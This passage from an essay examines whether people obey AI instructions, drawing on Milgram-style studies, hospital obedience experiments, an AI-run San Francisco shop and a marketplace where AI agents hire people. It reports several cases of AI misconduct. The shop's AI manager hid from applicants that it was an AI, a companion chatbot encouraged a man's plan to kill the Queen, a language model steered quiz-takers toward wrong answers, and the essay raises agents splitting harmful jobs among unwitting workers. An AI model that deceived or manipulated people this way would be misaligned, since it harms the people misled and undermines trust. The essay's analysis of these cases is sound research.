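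The role of such advice in an actual war is much harder to establish. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, from November 2026, says that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, had helped the military hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. According to Outlook India, Palantir disputes the claim of over-reliance on AI and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

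The system reportedly used Anthropic's Claude. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a June interview that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not published its findings by November 26. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether an officer deferred to a recommendation, had no time to check it, or relied on the same outdated intelligence as the software. The case therefore can't be counted as an example of people obeying AI, though it would be an important one if the findings showed that they did.

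### Too much following and too little

People are most likely to follow a system's wrong instructions when it offers the only direction they notice, when they doubt their own judgment, and when they can't see an error until they have acted on it. They are most likely to disregard correct instructions when false alarms are common or when the instruction conflicts with what a crowd is doing, a human authority or their own view of the situation. Time pressure can cause either error. It stops an evacuee from looking for another exit, and it stops a dispatcher from working out whether an unexplained alert is one of the rare correct ones.

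Expertise is hard to separate from these conditions. The dispatchers and pilots who disregarded good instructions were professionals with their own procedures, while most of the people who followed bad ones were students or online volunteers doing something unfamiliar. Professionals might defer just as much if they had nothing else to rely on. Researchers could test this by giving trained dispatchers simulated calls and varying only how often the alerts are false. If dispatchers ignored correct alerts even when nearly all alerts were correct, false alarms alone would not explain the Copenhagen result.

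The same home-care worker could follow a harmful instruction or ignore a correct warning. If she is alone with an unconscious client and her app tells her to give him sugar, she may do it because she has no other guidance, even though he could choke. If the app has sent five false reports of falls that week, she may ignore the sixth when he really has fallen.

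## What changes when more capable systems give the orders

A more capable system would send the home-care worker fewer false alarms, giving her better reason to act on each one but less reason to question the system when it was wrong. Much of the effect of greater capability on perceived knowledge can be worked out with arithmetic. The effects on enforcement and role pressure are harder to predict, because AI systems with real power over staff are new and the best-documented example, which ran a gift shop, is only one case.

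### When the system is usually right

Suppose a worker and a system answer the same yes-or-no question, such as whether a client can safely wait two more hours for a visit. The worker is right 80 percent of the time and the system 90 percent. Their errors are independent, meaning that the system is equally likely to be wrong whether the worker is right or wrong. If they disagree, how likely is the system to be right?

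On a yes-or-no question, they disagree only when exactly one of them is right. If *w* is the worker's accuracy and *s* the system's, the system alone is right with probability s(1 − w), and the worker alone is right with probability w(1 − s). So:

P(system right, given a disagreement) = s(1 − w) / [s(1 − w) + w(1 − s)]

With these figures, that is 0.18 / 0.26, or 69 percent. If the system's accuracy rises to 99 percent, the result becomes 0.198 / 0.206, or 96 percent. The table shows what would happen over 1,000 questions.

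| Out of 1,000 questions | System 90% accurate | System 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| They disagree | 260 | 206 |
| Only the system is right | 180 | 198 |
| Only the worker is right | 80 | 8 |
| Both are wrong | 20 | 2 |

The worker spots the same share of the system's errors in both columns, disagreeing with 80 of 100 in the first and 8 of 10 in the second. But for every correct objection, she makes about two mistaken ones in the first column and about 25 in the second. The Copenhagen dispatchers had a similar problem with their alerts, though here the false alarms are the worker's own doubts.

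If she has only her own opinion to go on, and all mistakes are equally harmful, she should defer to both systems. The greater accuracy matters more for whether she should check. Suppose she can phone a nurse who will know the answer. She should call if her chance of being right, multiplied by the harm the call would then prevent, outweighs the trouble of calling. That harm has to be about three times the trouble of calling with the 90 percent system, and about 26 times with the 99 percent system. With the more accurate system, a dispute over a cleaning visit might no longer justify a call, but one over a diabetic client's insulin still would.

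That distinction may be hard to keep making. If the nurse phones about every disagreement with the more accurate system, she will side with the system about 25 times out of 26. Many people would stop phoning after far fewer calls, perhaps even about insulin. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. This bias can develop from a habit that was reasonable for most of the instructions that produced it.

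Her judgment may also get worse if she stops using it. If her accuracy fell to 60 percent, the 99 percent accurate system would be right in 98.5 percent of their disagreements, so deferring would look even more sensible. But she would notice only 60 percent of the system's errors, instead of 80 percent.

All of this assumes that the system's errors are spread evenly. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 questions involve serious danger, and that 8 of the system's 10 errors fall among them. The system is still 99 percent accurate overall, but only 60 percent accurate on the dangerous questions. If the worker still answers 80 percent of those correctly, she will be right in 73 percent of their disagreements about them, rather than the 4 percent someone would expect from the system's overall accuracy. Such clustering is plausible because dangerous situations are often unusual, so a system may have had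 little data on them.

Shared errors cause a different problem, because the worker can't catch a mistake she also makes. If she and the 90 percent system use the same outdated client record, 8 of the system's 10 errors in every 100 questions might also be hers, leaving only 2 she can catch. They would disagree 14 times, and the system would be right in 12 of those, so it would look more trustworthy in a disagreement than it did when their errors were independent.

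The calculation fails if the system has the wrong aim. A scheduling system could be 99 percent accurate at finding the route with the least driving, and a worker could agree that it has found the shortest route but still object because the client needs insulin before dinner. The system's accuracy at minimizing driving gives her no reason to defer to it on whether the schedule meets the client's needs. A more capable system with the same aim would only be better at shortening the drive.

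Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, distinguish three kinds of progress in AI systems: choosing better actions, acting in more places, and taking actions that people can authorize, check and reverse. They find that the evidence is generally stronger for the first two than for the third. They also caution against reading too much into a popular measure of AI progress, the length of the tasks a system can complete half the time. Many jobs need far better than 50 percent reliability. But a worker rarely knows how accurate a system is on the type of question she faces, and may judge it by its reputation for doing difficult things.

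### An AI manager that lost its own handbook

To enforce a rule, a manager has to remember it, notice when someone breaks it and respond. In April 2026, the research company Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, and put an AI agent called Luna in charge. Luna ran on one of Anthropic's Claude models. Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to make a profit.

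Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after one call of five to 15 minutes. It sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked.

Luna also wrote an employee handbook. According to TechFeed's summary of an article in The Decoder, the handbook called for a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, and dismissal if the lateness continued. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts and once opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals because it had lost track of the handbook.

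The employee also ignored direct instructions. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Luna approved a snack run on the company card and then withdrew its approval, but the employee bought the snacks anyway. When the employee announced another trip, Luna replied "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop.

Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna first proposed a warning. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that it recommended dismissal only after a member of Andon's staff pointed out that the employee had already had warnings. People at the company then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. In a blog post quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Andon Labs described the first known firing by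 an AI boss as "one where we had to remind her to act".

For most of that time, Luna was worse at enforcing punctuality than a time clock connected to the payroll would have been. It could discuss lateness and arrange extra training, but it didn't keep a complete record or follow through on its own policy. An employee could reasonably conclude that ignoring Luna was safe. Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson said a human boss would probably have fired the person much sooner.

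Better models might close this gap. TechFeed reports that Andon Labs replayed the decision with seven models, three times each. Four recommended dismissal every time, and the more capable models tended to recommend it more consistently, although one model never did. Three runs per model is very few. The replays also tested whether a model would dismiss someone once it was considering the question, which is not where Luna had the most trouble. The models were not strict in general, since they recommended an applicant with several warning signs in their record in all 21 replays of a later hiring decision.

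KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* reports that by December 2026, a tablet on the shop counter showed that Luna was running on Claude Fable 5.2, a much newer model. It would be interesting to compare lateness before and after the upgrade, but the results would be hard to interpret because everyone who works there now knows that the shop has dismissed someone for being late.

More capable systems can also watch for more kinds of deviation. Claw Times, citing NBC News, reports that Luna could view still images from the shop's security camera and wrote stricter phone rules into the handbook after seeing an employee using a phone during a slow hour. A simple routing app can log a driver's location and button presses, but a system that interprets images and messages could penalize someone for chatting or looking bored. Luna was inconsistent, tightening the phone rules but failing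 to record 11 late arrivals. Unpredictable enforcement may make people more careful, or it may convince them that the rules don't matter.

### What Andon's workers reported

One of the shop's remaining employees seemed untroubled by having an AI boss. In Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026), he called the work "the easiest job I've ever had" and his boss "a damn near non-entity". He said the dismissed colleague had been unreliable, and he was more worried about Luna's failure to make money. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports, by contrast, that employees found working for an algorithmic boss "nauseating" and "disgusting". It doesn't identify who said this or what prompted it, so the interview is better evidence, though it is only one person's view.

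Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm under an AI manager called Mona. Gulf News' *An AI manager hires staff, handles orders, and runs daily operations* reports that a barista there said the pay was competitive, but that Mona often contacted him outside working hours and overlooked his requests for time off. In The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*, employees and the company describe the two AI bosses as "kind, but sometimes dumb".

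A painter Luna hired to decorate the San Francisco shop objected to being a subject in somebody's AI experiment but finished the job. Claw Times quotes the painter's explanation, "I am just a worker trying to do a job." This is closer to obedience than anything the shop's own employees described, although the painter presumably also wanted to be paid.

None of these people depended entirely on the AI for their income. Andon Labs formally employed the shop's staff, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections. People prompted, reviewed and carried out the dismissal, which doesn't fit Petersson's description of the company's AI-run businesses as having no human decision-makers, reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. Luna also told Sherwood News that it sent major decisions to a human board for approval.

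The shop is therefore better evidence of how an AI manager behaved than of how people respond to one with real power. An employee who could lose a month's rent because of Luna's judgment might not have bought the snacks. Andon Labs could not ethically create that situation as an experiment, but ordinary employers may create it in their own workplaces.

### Rank and persuasion

Greater capability does not by itself give a system a higher rank. Zhu and Cai point out that a model can reason well without any authority to act, and that somebody can give a weak model broad access. If role pressure depends on a recognized position, upgrading the model needn't increase that pressure. But employers have more reason to give a higher position to a system that works well.

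A capable system could also sound less repetitive than the robots in the file-renaming experiments. A current language model can respond to a particular objection and explain why the work matters. This might keep people working longer, although Milgram's experimenter tended to lose participants when he tried to argue, perhaps because arguing suggests that the instruction is open to discussion.

There is evidence that AI can talk people into choices that cost them money. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues paid people for correct answers in an online quiz. During the quiz, each participant chatted with either the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus for persuading them. Both pushed participants toward particular answers. Participants went along with the model more often than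 with the human, whether the answer it promoted was right or wrong. When the model promoted wrong answers, they scored lower and earned less.

Picking a quiz answer is a small action, and the participants had no reason to think it would harm anyone. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about reliance but weak evidence about obedience. The model is also old, so newer ones may well be more persuasive.

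*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a British criminal case in which Jaswant Singh Chail, a mentally ill young man, told a companion chatbot that he intended to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot called this "very wise" and told him he could do it. He was carrying a crossbow when police arrested him in the grounds of a royal residence in 2021. According to Krook, the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he acted. Chail brought the plan to the chatbot, so the case concerns an AI strengthening an existing intention, and one case can't show how often that happens.

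Persuasion can remove the reluctance that leads people to refuse. If the scheduling system convinces the home-care worker that her client can safely wait for insulin, she will follow the route without feeling that she is obeying anyone. A button for declining unsafe instructions would not help, because she would believe the instruction was safe. Krook adds that an AI agent with a payment card can offer money as well as arguments, a combination the quiz did not test.

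### Errands for an unknown employer

RentAHuman, an online marketplace launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for tasks the agents can't do themselves. The task in one listing that Krook quotes was to bring a cold Pepsi to a man named David at the door of a club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 listings publicly visible on February 20. These offered 12,049 places for workers, because a single listing can ask hundreds of people to do the same thing. The median price was $25 per person. The site had 539,000 registered workers by its own count, and the listings had attracted 50,953 applications, but workers had filled only 295 of the places.

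Of the 303 listings, 99 (32.7 percent) were posted through channels designed for software. The share posted by AI agents could be higher or lower, since a person can use those channels too, and an agent controlling a web browser would look like a person. Simple screening rules flagged 52 listings (17.2 percent) as suspect, and Mehta and Deshkumar judged only one of those to be a false alarm. The suspect listings mostly involved fraud and deception.

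The marketplace had grown by May 31. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) reports 981 listings on that date, all but one of them on RentAHuman. Of these, 779 described actual tasks, and the platforms' labels named an agent or bot as the requester for 72, or about 9 percent. The labels are unreliable, so this figure doesn't show that AI agents were using the marketplace less than in February. In the February data, the site had labeled all 99 listings from software channels as coming from a human. A worker on RentAHuman often can't tell whether a person or an AI agent is giving the instructions.

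The employer, however, can demand a lot of information about the worker. Nearly half of the 779 tasks required physical action, 37 percent required photographs as proof, and 31 percent required proof of identity. About a fifth involved repeated checks. Among tasks labeled as coming from agents or bots, 75 percent required physical action, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55 percent of those labeled human. YeckehZaare treats that difference as a hypothesis, partly because the agent listings came from only 20 displayed names. Still, an employer with no physical presence can enforce its instructions by withholding payment until the worker provides proof.

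Krook is more concerned about what the workers can't see. An AI agent could divide a harmful job into ordinary errands and hire a different person for each one, so the workers might not know they were contributing to a crime. Krook mainly asks who would then be legally responsible, but the argument also matters for obedience research. Every participant in Milgram's experiment faced an order he could recognize as harmful and refuse, whereas workers whose errands all look harmless would receive no such order.

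The same thing can happen without a criminal plan. Suppose the home-care agency's system tells the morning worker to leave a client's insulin to the evening worker, and tells the evening worker that the client has already had it. Each instruction seems reasonable to the worker who receives it, so neither has to be deferential to comply, and the client goes without insulin. Letting the workers see each other's instructions would help here, but training them to stand up to the system would not.

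People in criminal gangs and companies have long divided up harmful work. Krook connects this to the older "many hands" problem, in which so many people contribute to a bad outcome that nobody is clearly responsible. A capable AI agent could make such work easier to divide by writing all the instructions, recruiting strangers and keeping track of the pieces. But dividing a job also creates new ways for it to fail. Someone may not turn up, or may ask what the errand is for, and each extra person leaves more messages and payments for investigators to find.

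No study has yet documented an AI agent deliberately dividing a harmful job among people who didn't know its purpose. Mehta and Deshkumar found direct evidence of people using RentAHuman's automated channels for abuse, but only suggestive evidence of agents posting tasks on their own initiative. They also screened each listing separately, so they might miss a harmful plan split across several listings, just as a worker would. To find such a plan, a marketplace would have to compare listings from the same account, and an agent could evade that by using several accounts.

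Researchers could measure how much refusal depends on knowing about the whole project. They could invent a harmful project, divide it into small tasks, and describe the full project to only half of the participants before asking all of them which tasks they would accept. If the informed half refused far more often, telling people the purpose of their work would be a promising safeguard. If both halves refused at about the same rate, ignorance would not be the main problem.

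### Reasons to expect more resistance

People may become less willing to follow AI systems as they take on more important decisions. In a 2025 survey by Workday, which sells human-resources software, 75 percent of respondents said they were comfortable working alongside AI agents, but only 30 percent were comfortable having one manage them. But the painter at Andon Market showed that discomfort is a poor predictor of behavior.

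The experiments on moral instructions give a better reason to expect resistance, because people in them complied less with an AI supervisor than with a human one. A scheduling program's instructions rarely raise an obvious moral problem. A system that can run a whole business may instruct people to mislead customers or dismiss colleagues, which people seem most inclined to resist when a machine gives the order.

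Workers can also organize, as Wikipedia's editors did when they won limits on an anti-vandalism bot. Jason Thatcher, who studied that dispute, described the outcome to the University of Colorado Boulder (2026) as "a bot-human-bot negotiation". But much of the editors' case depended on how many legitimate edits the bot would remove. If a more accurate bot wrongly accused one person a day instead of 90, that person's complaint would be just as valid, but far fewer people would share it. Greater accuracy could therefore weaken organized resistance even when the remaining errors are serious.

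Workers may have capable AI systems of their own, which could make it easier to challenge an instruction. In the earlier example, the worker is right 80 percent of the time and the employer's system is right 99 percent of the time, so when they disagree, she has only a 4 percent chance of being right. If she consults a second system that is as accurate as the employer's, and it agrees with her, her chance of being right goes back up to 80 percent, provided all the errors are independent. This works much less well if both systems are built on the same model, because they will probably make many of the same mistakes. She also needs time to consult the second system and permission to share the client's details with it.

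Some resistance will never appear in a workplace's records, because people who dislike AI managers may not take the job. Luna seems to have made a similar assumption. According to The Next Web, it explained that it left the AI out of its job ads because mentioning it would "likely deter good applicants". If employers do tell applicants about the AI, those who still take the job will tend to be the ones who mind least, so compliance in AI-managed workplaces could rise even as the public becomes more hostile to them. To measure this effect, researchers would have to count the people who turned the job down as well as those who took it and followed instructions.

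## How far laboratory results carry over to real stakes

An employer who wants to predict how staff will respond to an AI supervisor has to rely largely on small experiments with volunteers who had little to lose. Chance alone makes results from such small groups imprecise. Volunteers in a laboratory and employees at work also have partly different reasons to obey.

### How precise the figures are

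In the shock experiment by Grzyb and colleagues, 18 of 20 people obeyed the robot and 18 of 20 obeyed the professor, but groups of 20 give only a rough estimate of what people in general would do.

A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For small groups, statisticians often use Wilson's formula:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

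*p* is the share of people who obeyed, *n* is the number of people in the group and *z* is 1.96. The table applies the formula to the shock experiment and to the Manitoba file-renaming experiment. For Manitoba, it uses the counts most likely to have produced the experiment's percentages.

| Group | Obeyed to the end | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks, professor | 18 of 20 (90%) | 70% to 97% |
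| Shocks, robot | 18 of 20 (90%) | 70% to 97% |
| File renaming, human | 12 of 14 (86%) | 60% to 96% |
| File renaming, robot | 6 of 13 (46%) | 23% to 71% |

Extending the same method gives an interval for the gap between two groups. In the shock experiment, the true gap could be as large as about 21 points in either direction. In the file-renaming experiment, the human's advantage could be anywhere from about 4 to 65 points. If one of the 12 people who stayed for the human had left early, that advantage would no longer have been statistically significant.

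One experiment found no gap and the other found a human advantage of 40 points, but some of that difference could be chance. An actual advantage of 10 or 15 points would fit both results.

The intervals account only for chance variation in who took part. They are valid only if the participants were a random sample of the people we want to know about, but nobody sampled home-care workers. The uncertainty about how employees would behave is therefore greater than the table shows.

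### Who stands behind the robot

Participants in the Manitoba experiment cited trust in the researchers and a sense of duty to them as reasons for carrying on. Vice's *A robot made me do it* reports that some felt nervous or guilty when the robot said it would notify the lead researcher. They may therefore have been obeying the researchers rather than the robot.

People's stated reasons for complying may not be their actual reasons. Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) note that participants in trust experiments typically agree, when asked, that they complied because they trusted the system. The participants may be accepting whatever respectable reason the researcher offers.

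Orne and Holland (1968), in *On the Ecological Validity of Laboratory Deceptions*, argued that people who agree to take part in an experiment give the experimenter "carte blanche" to ask for things that would be unreasonable anywhere else. In one of Orne's earlier studies, participants did page after page of addition, working quickly and accurately for long periods even though they tore up each page when they finished it. By contrast, Orne and Holland predicted that an employer who kept asking a secretary to type a perfect letter, tear it up and type it again would need a new secretary after two or three rounds.

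In the Manitoba experiment, a robot or a human told participants to rename thousands of image files by hand, and 46 percent obeyed the robot, compared with 86 percent for the human. Much of the obedience to the robot could have come from people's general willingness to do tedious things for a study. That willingness can't explain why more people obeyed the human, because both groups had volunteered for the same study. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the difference between a human and a robot than about how many people would obey a robot elsewhere.

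A university's prestige doesn't seem essential to obedience. In *Doubting the power of prestige*, Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025) ran a modern version of Milgram's procedure inside and outside a university, and presented it as either science or marketing research. Neither the location nor the stated purpose made a significant difference to obedience. Like other shortened versions, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, but Milgram had also found fairly high obedience in his shabby Bridgeport office.

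People who sign up for marketing research have agreed to help whoever is running it, so those who obey a robot in such a study may really be obeying the researchers. This is a serious problem for testing whether a machine has authority of its own. Geiskkovitch and colleagues suggest that obedience may depend more on a robot's perceived authority status than on its body. The robot could easily get that status from the researchers.

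People in a laboratory may obey a robot because researchers are behind it. This is less of a problem for predicting what happens in workplaces, where an employer is behind the software. A home-care worker, for example, knows that her agency chose the scheduling system, pays her and can dismiss her. A robot backed by researchers may therefore be a reasonable model of workplace software. It is a much poorer model of an AI agent that hires strangers online, because those workers may not know who is behind the instructions.

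### Did people think they were hurting anyone?

Orne and Holland had a more damaging objection to Milgram's work. They thought that most participants assumed nobody could really get hurt. Someone who sees a scientist calmly taking notes while a man screams next door can conclude either that the scientist is cruel or that the man is all right, and Orne and Holland considered the second more plausible. They compared the participant to a volunteer who releases the blade of a stage magician's guillotine, who may be nervous but doesn't expect to hurt anyone.

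They supported this with an experiment in which people did things that looked much worse than pressing a switch. Five of six deeply hypnotized people threw fuming nitric acid at another person when told to, and so did all six people who were only pretending to be hypnotized. Participants also picked up a snake known to be poisonous and took a penny out of the acid with their bare fingers. Afterwards they said they had never doubted that the researchers had taken precautions, and the researchers had. The researchers' colleagues, who were not taking part in an experiment, refused every such request.

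Holland then reran Milgram's procedure. When he questioned participants carefully afterwards, three-quarters said they had not really believed in the deception. He had told a second group beforehand that something about the experiment would be "fishy", and a third group that the shocks were only a tenth as strong as the labels indicated. Neither group's obedience differed significantly from that of the people given the usual instructions. All three groups showed signs of severe anxiety, and an experimenter who didn't know who was in which group could not tell them apart. The sweating and trembling that Milgram observed are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that his participants believed the deception.

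Perry, Brannigan and colleagues later found support for the objection in an unpublished analysis from Milgram's archive by his assistant, Taketo Murata, which they discuss in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2020). In 18 of the 23 versions, people who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than people who didn't. If belief made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1 percent of the time. Perry said in a statement quoted in PJ Media's *Science, Unsettled* (2019) that people who believed the learner was in pain were about two and a half times as likely to defy the experimenter. PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019) describes an earlier analysis of 91 interviews recorded immediately after the sessions. Most of the obedient participants in those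 interviews justified continuing by saying that the learner was not really being harmed.

A rough estimate can be made by assuming that half of Milgram's participants fully believed in the shocks and using the 43.6 percent obedience rate that Haslam and colleagues found across 21 versions. If Perry's figure is a ratio of probabilities, about 19 percent of the full believers would have obeyed to the end, compared with 68 percent of everyone else. If it is a ratio of odds, as statistical models often report, the rates would be about 33 and 55 percent. On either reading, a substantial minority of people who were sure they were hurting someone continued to 450 volts, but far fewer than the well-known 65 percent.

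The calculation assumes that belief affected obedience, but obedience may also have affected what people later said they believed. Someone who has just pressed the 450-volt switch despite a man's screams has a strong motive to say he never believed the shocks were real. Holland's comparison avoids this problem because he told people what to expect before they started, and he found no significant effect. But most of his ordinary group already doubted the shocks, so telling others that the shocks were weak could hardly have changed much.

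Milgram's rebuttal, reported in Russell's *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies* (2024), was that 80.1 percent of participants later said the shocks were fully or probably real. This is compatible with Perry's finding because Milgram counted people who thought the shocks were "probably" real as believers, while Perry compared full believers with everyone else. Doris, Niemi and Machery (2024), in *True believers*, argue that disbelief can't easily explain participants' behavior in the original experiments and their many replications, and fits poorly with participants' own accounts.

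Russell's reply does not depend on most participants having believed the shocks were real. A wall separated the teacher from the learner, so even a suspicious teacher could not be certain that the learner was unharmed. Anyone who carried on was risking another man's safety on a hunch, and could have avoided that risk by stopping. Some suspicious participants reasoned this way, including one who said that, "plant or not", he was not going to take a chance on the learner getting hurt.

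This is a good defense of Milgram's moral point. It is less useful for prediction, because people may be much more willing to take a small risk of hurting someone than to hurt someone for certain. But workers face uncertainty too. The home-care worker doesn't know that a late insulin visit will injure her client. She may think it probably won't, or that the agency has made other arrangements.

The assumption of safety that Orne and Holland described is common at work. They pointed out that people drive away from a garage without checking the brakes and take whatever pills a doctor prescribes, because society could not function without that kind of trust. Their participants were right to trust the researchers, but a worker who assumes that a scheduling system has a safeguard against dangerous routes could be wrong. So if disbelief explains much of Milgram's result, that result is weaker evidence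 of obedience in the strict sense but still relevant to reliance.

Real stakes also do not reliably make people kinder. *What we say and what we do* reports an experiment in which participants could keep money by letting another person receive electric shocks. They kept more when the money and shocks were real than when the choice was hypothetical. The researchers excluded anyone who expressed disbelief, and found no significant association between belief ratings and the amount participants kept. Nobody ordered participants to keep the money, so the experiment did not test obedience, but it suggests that people who only imagine an AI supervisor may overestimate how well they would behave.

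### A procedure built to get high obedience

Milgram's obedience rates also reflect deliberate design choices. Russell describes how Milgram ran pilot studies before the first official experiment and adjusted the procedure to "maximize obedience". He paid participants before they started, which probably made them feel they had accepted a contract, and raised the voltage in small steps so that each shock was only a little worse than the last. After noticing that people in an early pilot looked away from the learner before pressing the switch, he put the learner behind a wall.

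In the last of those pilots, the teacher could neither see nor hear the learner, and nearly everyone continued to the final shock. With obedience near 100 percent, Milgram could not have measured what increased it, so he had the learner pound on the wall in the official experiment. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique published in 2026, argues that Milgram strategically constructed the gloomy lesson of his research and that readers then treated it as a settled fact about human nature.

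The silent pilot, in which participants heard no protest from the learner, is a warning for anyone designing a workplace app. A dispatcher who reschedules strangers' visits from an office may hear no protest either. The home-care worker knows her clients, so her position is closer to that of participants in Milgram's unpublished Relationship condition. He had 20 people bring an acquaintance to the laboratory, and only 15 percent of them shocked that person to the end. Participants may have cared more about the learner or found it harder to suspect a friend of acting. One refused to continue, saying, "I can't take that chance," although he told the experimenter that he didn't believe the shocks were real.

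The experimenter was also less consistent than Milgram's reports suggest. Archival research cited by Russell found that the experimenter used the prods out of order, invented new ones, and urged one woman to continue 26 times. During one session he left the room, supposedly to ask the learner if he was willing to go on. A robot with a fixed script can't improvise like this. If it gets less obedience than Milgram's experimenter did, some of the difference may come from his improvising rather than his being human. An AI system that can hold a conversation might improvise too.

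### Following a cause instead of an order

Researchers also disagree about what participants thought they were doing for the experimenter. Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity*, argue that people do terrible things under authority because they identify with it and come to see those things as virtuous, rather than because they conform blindly. On this account, Milgram's participants believed they were serving science.

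The experiments on prods that Uzelac and Yang describe fit this view. Burger, Girgis and Manning (2011) found that direct orders were the least effective prods. In later work, appeals to science did better, although the sequence of the prods may explain part of the pattern.

If people follow a cause, they should go further for one that impresses them more. In *Engaged followership and toxic science*, Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022) told people that an online version of Milgram's task would advance either neuroscience or social science. In two studies, people completed more trials for neuroscience, which the researchers expected them to see as more typical of real science. The third study did not replicate the result. Bègue and Vezirian found that ordinary people could agree to hurt and kill an animal in the name of science. That shows how far people will go for a respected cause, but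 on its own it doesn't separate the effect of the cause from that of the authority of the scientists who represent it.

People can sweat and tremble while pursuing something they believe in, despite critics' objections, because they can value research and still hate what it requires. In a virtual-reality version of Milgram's experiment that Uzelac and Yang describe, people who identified more with science hesitated more and did more to help the learner, while reporting less stress. *Shock Treatment*, another digital restaging, found that whether people complied or resisted depended on how much they identified with each of the competing sides.

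If compliance depends on rank, as Milgram's account suggests, an employer could increase it by giving an AI supervisor a formal title. On this account, the title would have little effect, and workers would comply most when they thought the instruction served something they cared about. The home-care worker probably identifies more with her client than with the agency's wish to reduce driving. She would then be more likely to comply if told "This route gets help to a client who has fallen" than "The system requires this route", even if the first message were false.

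### Two hospitals, two results

In 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues tested obedience among nurses doing their own jobs by having a stranger telephone 22 of them on night duty. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, the caller said he was Dr. Smith from the psychiatry department and asked each nurse to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams, the drug was not on the ward's approved list, and the hospital did not allow nurses to give medicine on a telephone order.

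Twenty-one of the 22 nurses prepared to give the drug, which was actually a placebo, before a hidden observer stopped them. When the researchers described the same situation to 33 other nurses and nursing students, 31 said they would refuse.

In 1977, Rank and Jacobson telephoned 18 nurses with an order for an overdose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew well. The caller used the name of a real doctor on the staff, and the nurses could consult colleagues. Only two of the 18 prepared to give the overdose.

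Sampling error can't explain the difference in compliance between the two studies. The 95 percent intervals are 78 to 99 percent for Hofling's nurses and 3 to 33 percent for Rank and Jacobson's. But Rank and Jacobson's nurses knew the drug, knew of the doctor and could discuss the order with others, and the hospital and decade were different too. JoVE, a publisher of science-education material, attributes the lower compliance to the chance to discuss decisions. Knowledge of the drug could explain it just as well. The known doctor probably doesn't, since his name should have made the order more credible.

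In Hofling's study, about half of the 21 nurses who complied had not noticed that the dose was too high. The rest trusted the doctor's knowledge and assumed the dose was safe. Few if any of them seem to have thought they were about to hurt the patient, so we can learn little from the study about how many nurses would follow an order they knew was harmful.

The hospital study does show that a pattern found in the laboratory can disappear outside it. Milgram's experimenter lost most of his power when he gave orders by telephone, but nearly all the nurses complied with Dr. Smith, whom they knew only as a voice on the telephone. They told the researchers afterwards that doctors often gave orders by phone, against the rules, and became annoyed if a nurse refused. The nurses were used to receiving orders this way, whereas a laboratory participant would find it unusual for an experimenter to leave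 the room and start telephoning. Workers who get all their instructions from an app may similarly see no reason to take an instruction less seriously because they can't see or hear anyone giving it.

More recent simulations fall between the two hospital results. Simply Psychology describes one from 2020 in which 24 of 48 pediatric resuscitation teams followed an incorrect drug order from an actor playing a senior doctor. In another, from 2022, 21 of 59 students training as paramedics or respiratory therapists did not directly challenge a senior doctor who kept failing to insert a patient's breathing tube. Those students were not carrying out an order themselves, so the result is not directly comparable.

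### How jobs differ from experiments

Besides monitoring and penalties, employees face other pressures that the volunteers did not. Research on hospital wards shows that liability, time pressure and colleagues can affect compliance.

Nurses in *A grounded theory of the implementation of medical orders by clinical nurses* worried that carrying out an order wrongly would bring legal trouble or hurt their professional standing. They usually checked doctors' orders carefully, often in pairs, but on busy wards they sometimes skipped the check and followed routine. They also tended to conceal mistakes and record orders as completely carried out, so an employer who relied on those records would overestimate compliance.

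Colleagues can make people more or less likely to comply. *The role of organizational and professional cultures in medication safety*, a review of earlier research, reports that newly qualified nurses felt obliged to go along with existing practices, some of them unsafe, for fear of "rocking the boat". In one version of Milgram's experiment, by contrast, 90 percent of participants stopped after watching others refuse. The table shows how each difference between an ordinary job and a typical experiment is likely to affect compliance.

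| What differs at work | Effect on compliance | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Wages and ratings | Up | Refusing can cost hours or the job, while volunteers could leave without penalty |
| Repetition | Mostly up | Hundreds of sensible instructions make checking seem pointless, though repeated errors teach people to doubt |
| Training | Down for familiar tasks | Workers can recognize a dangerous order, unless their training tells them to follow the system |
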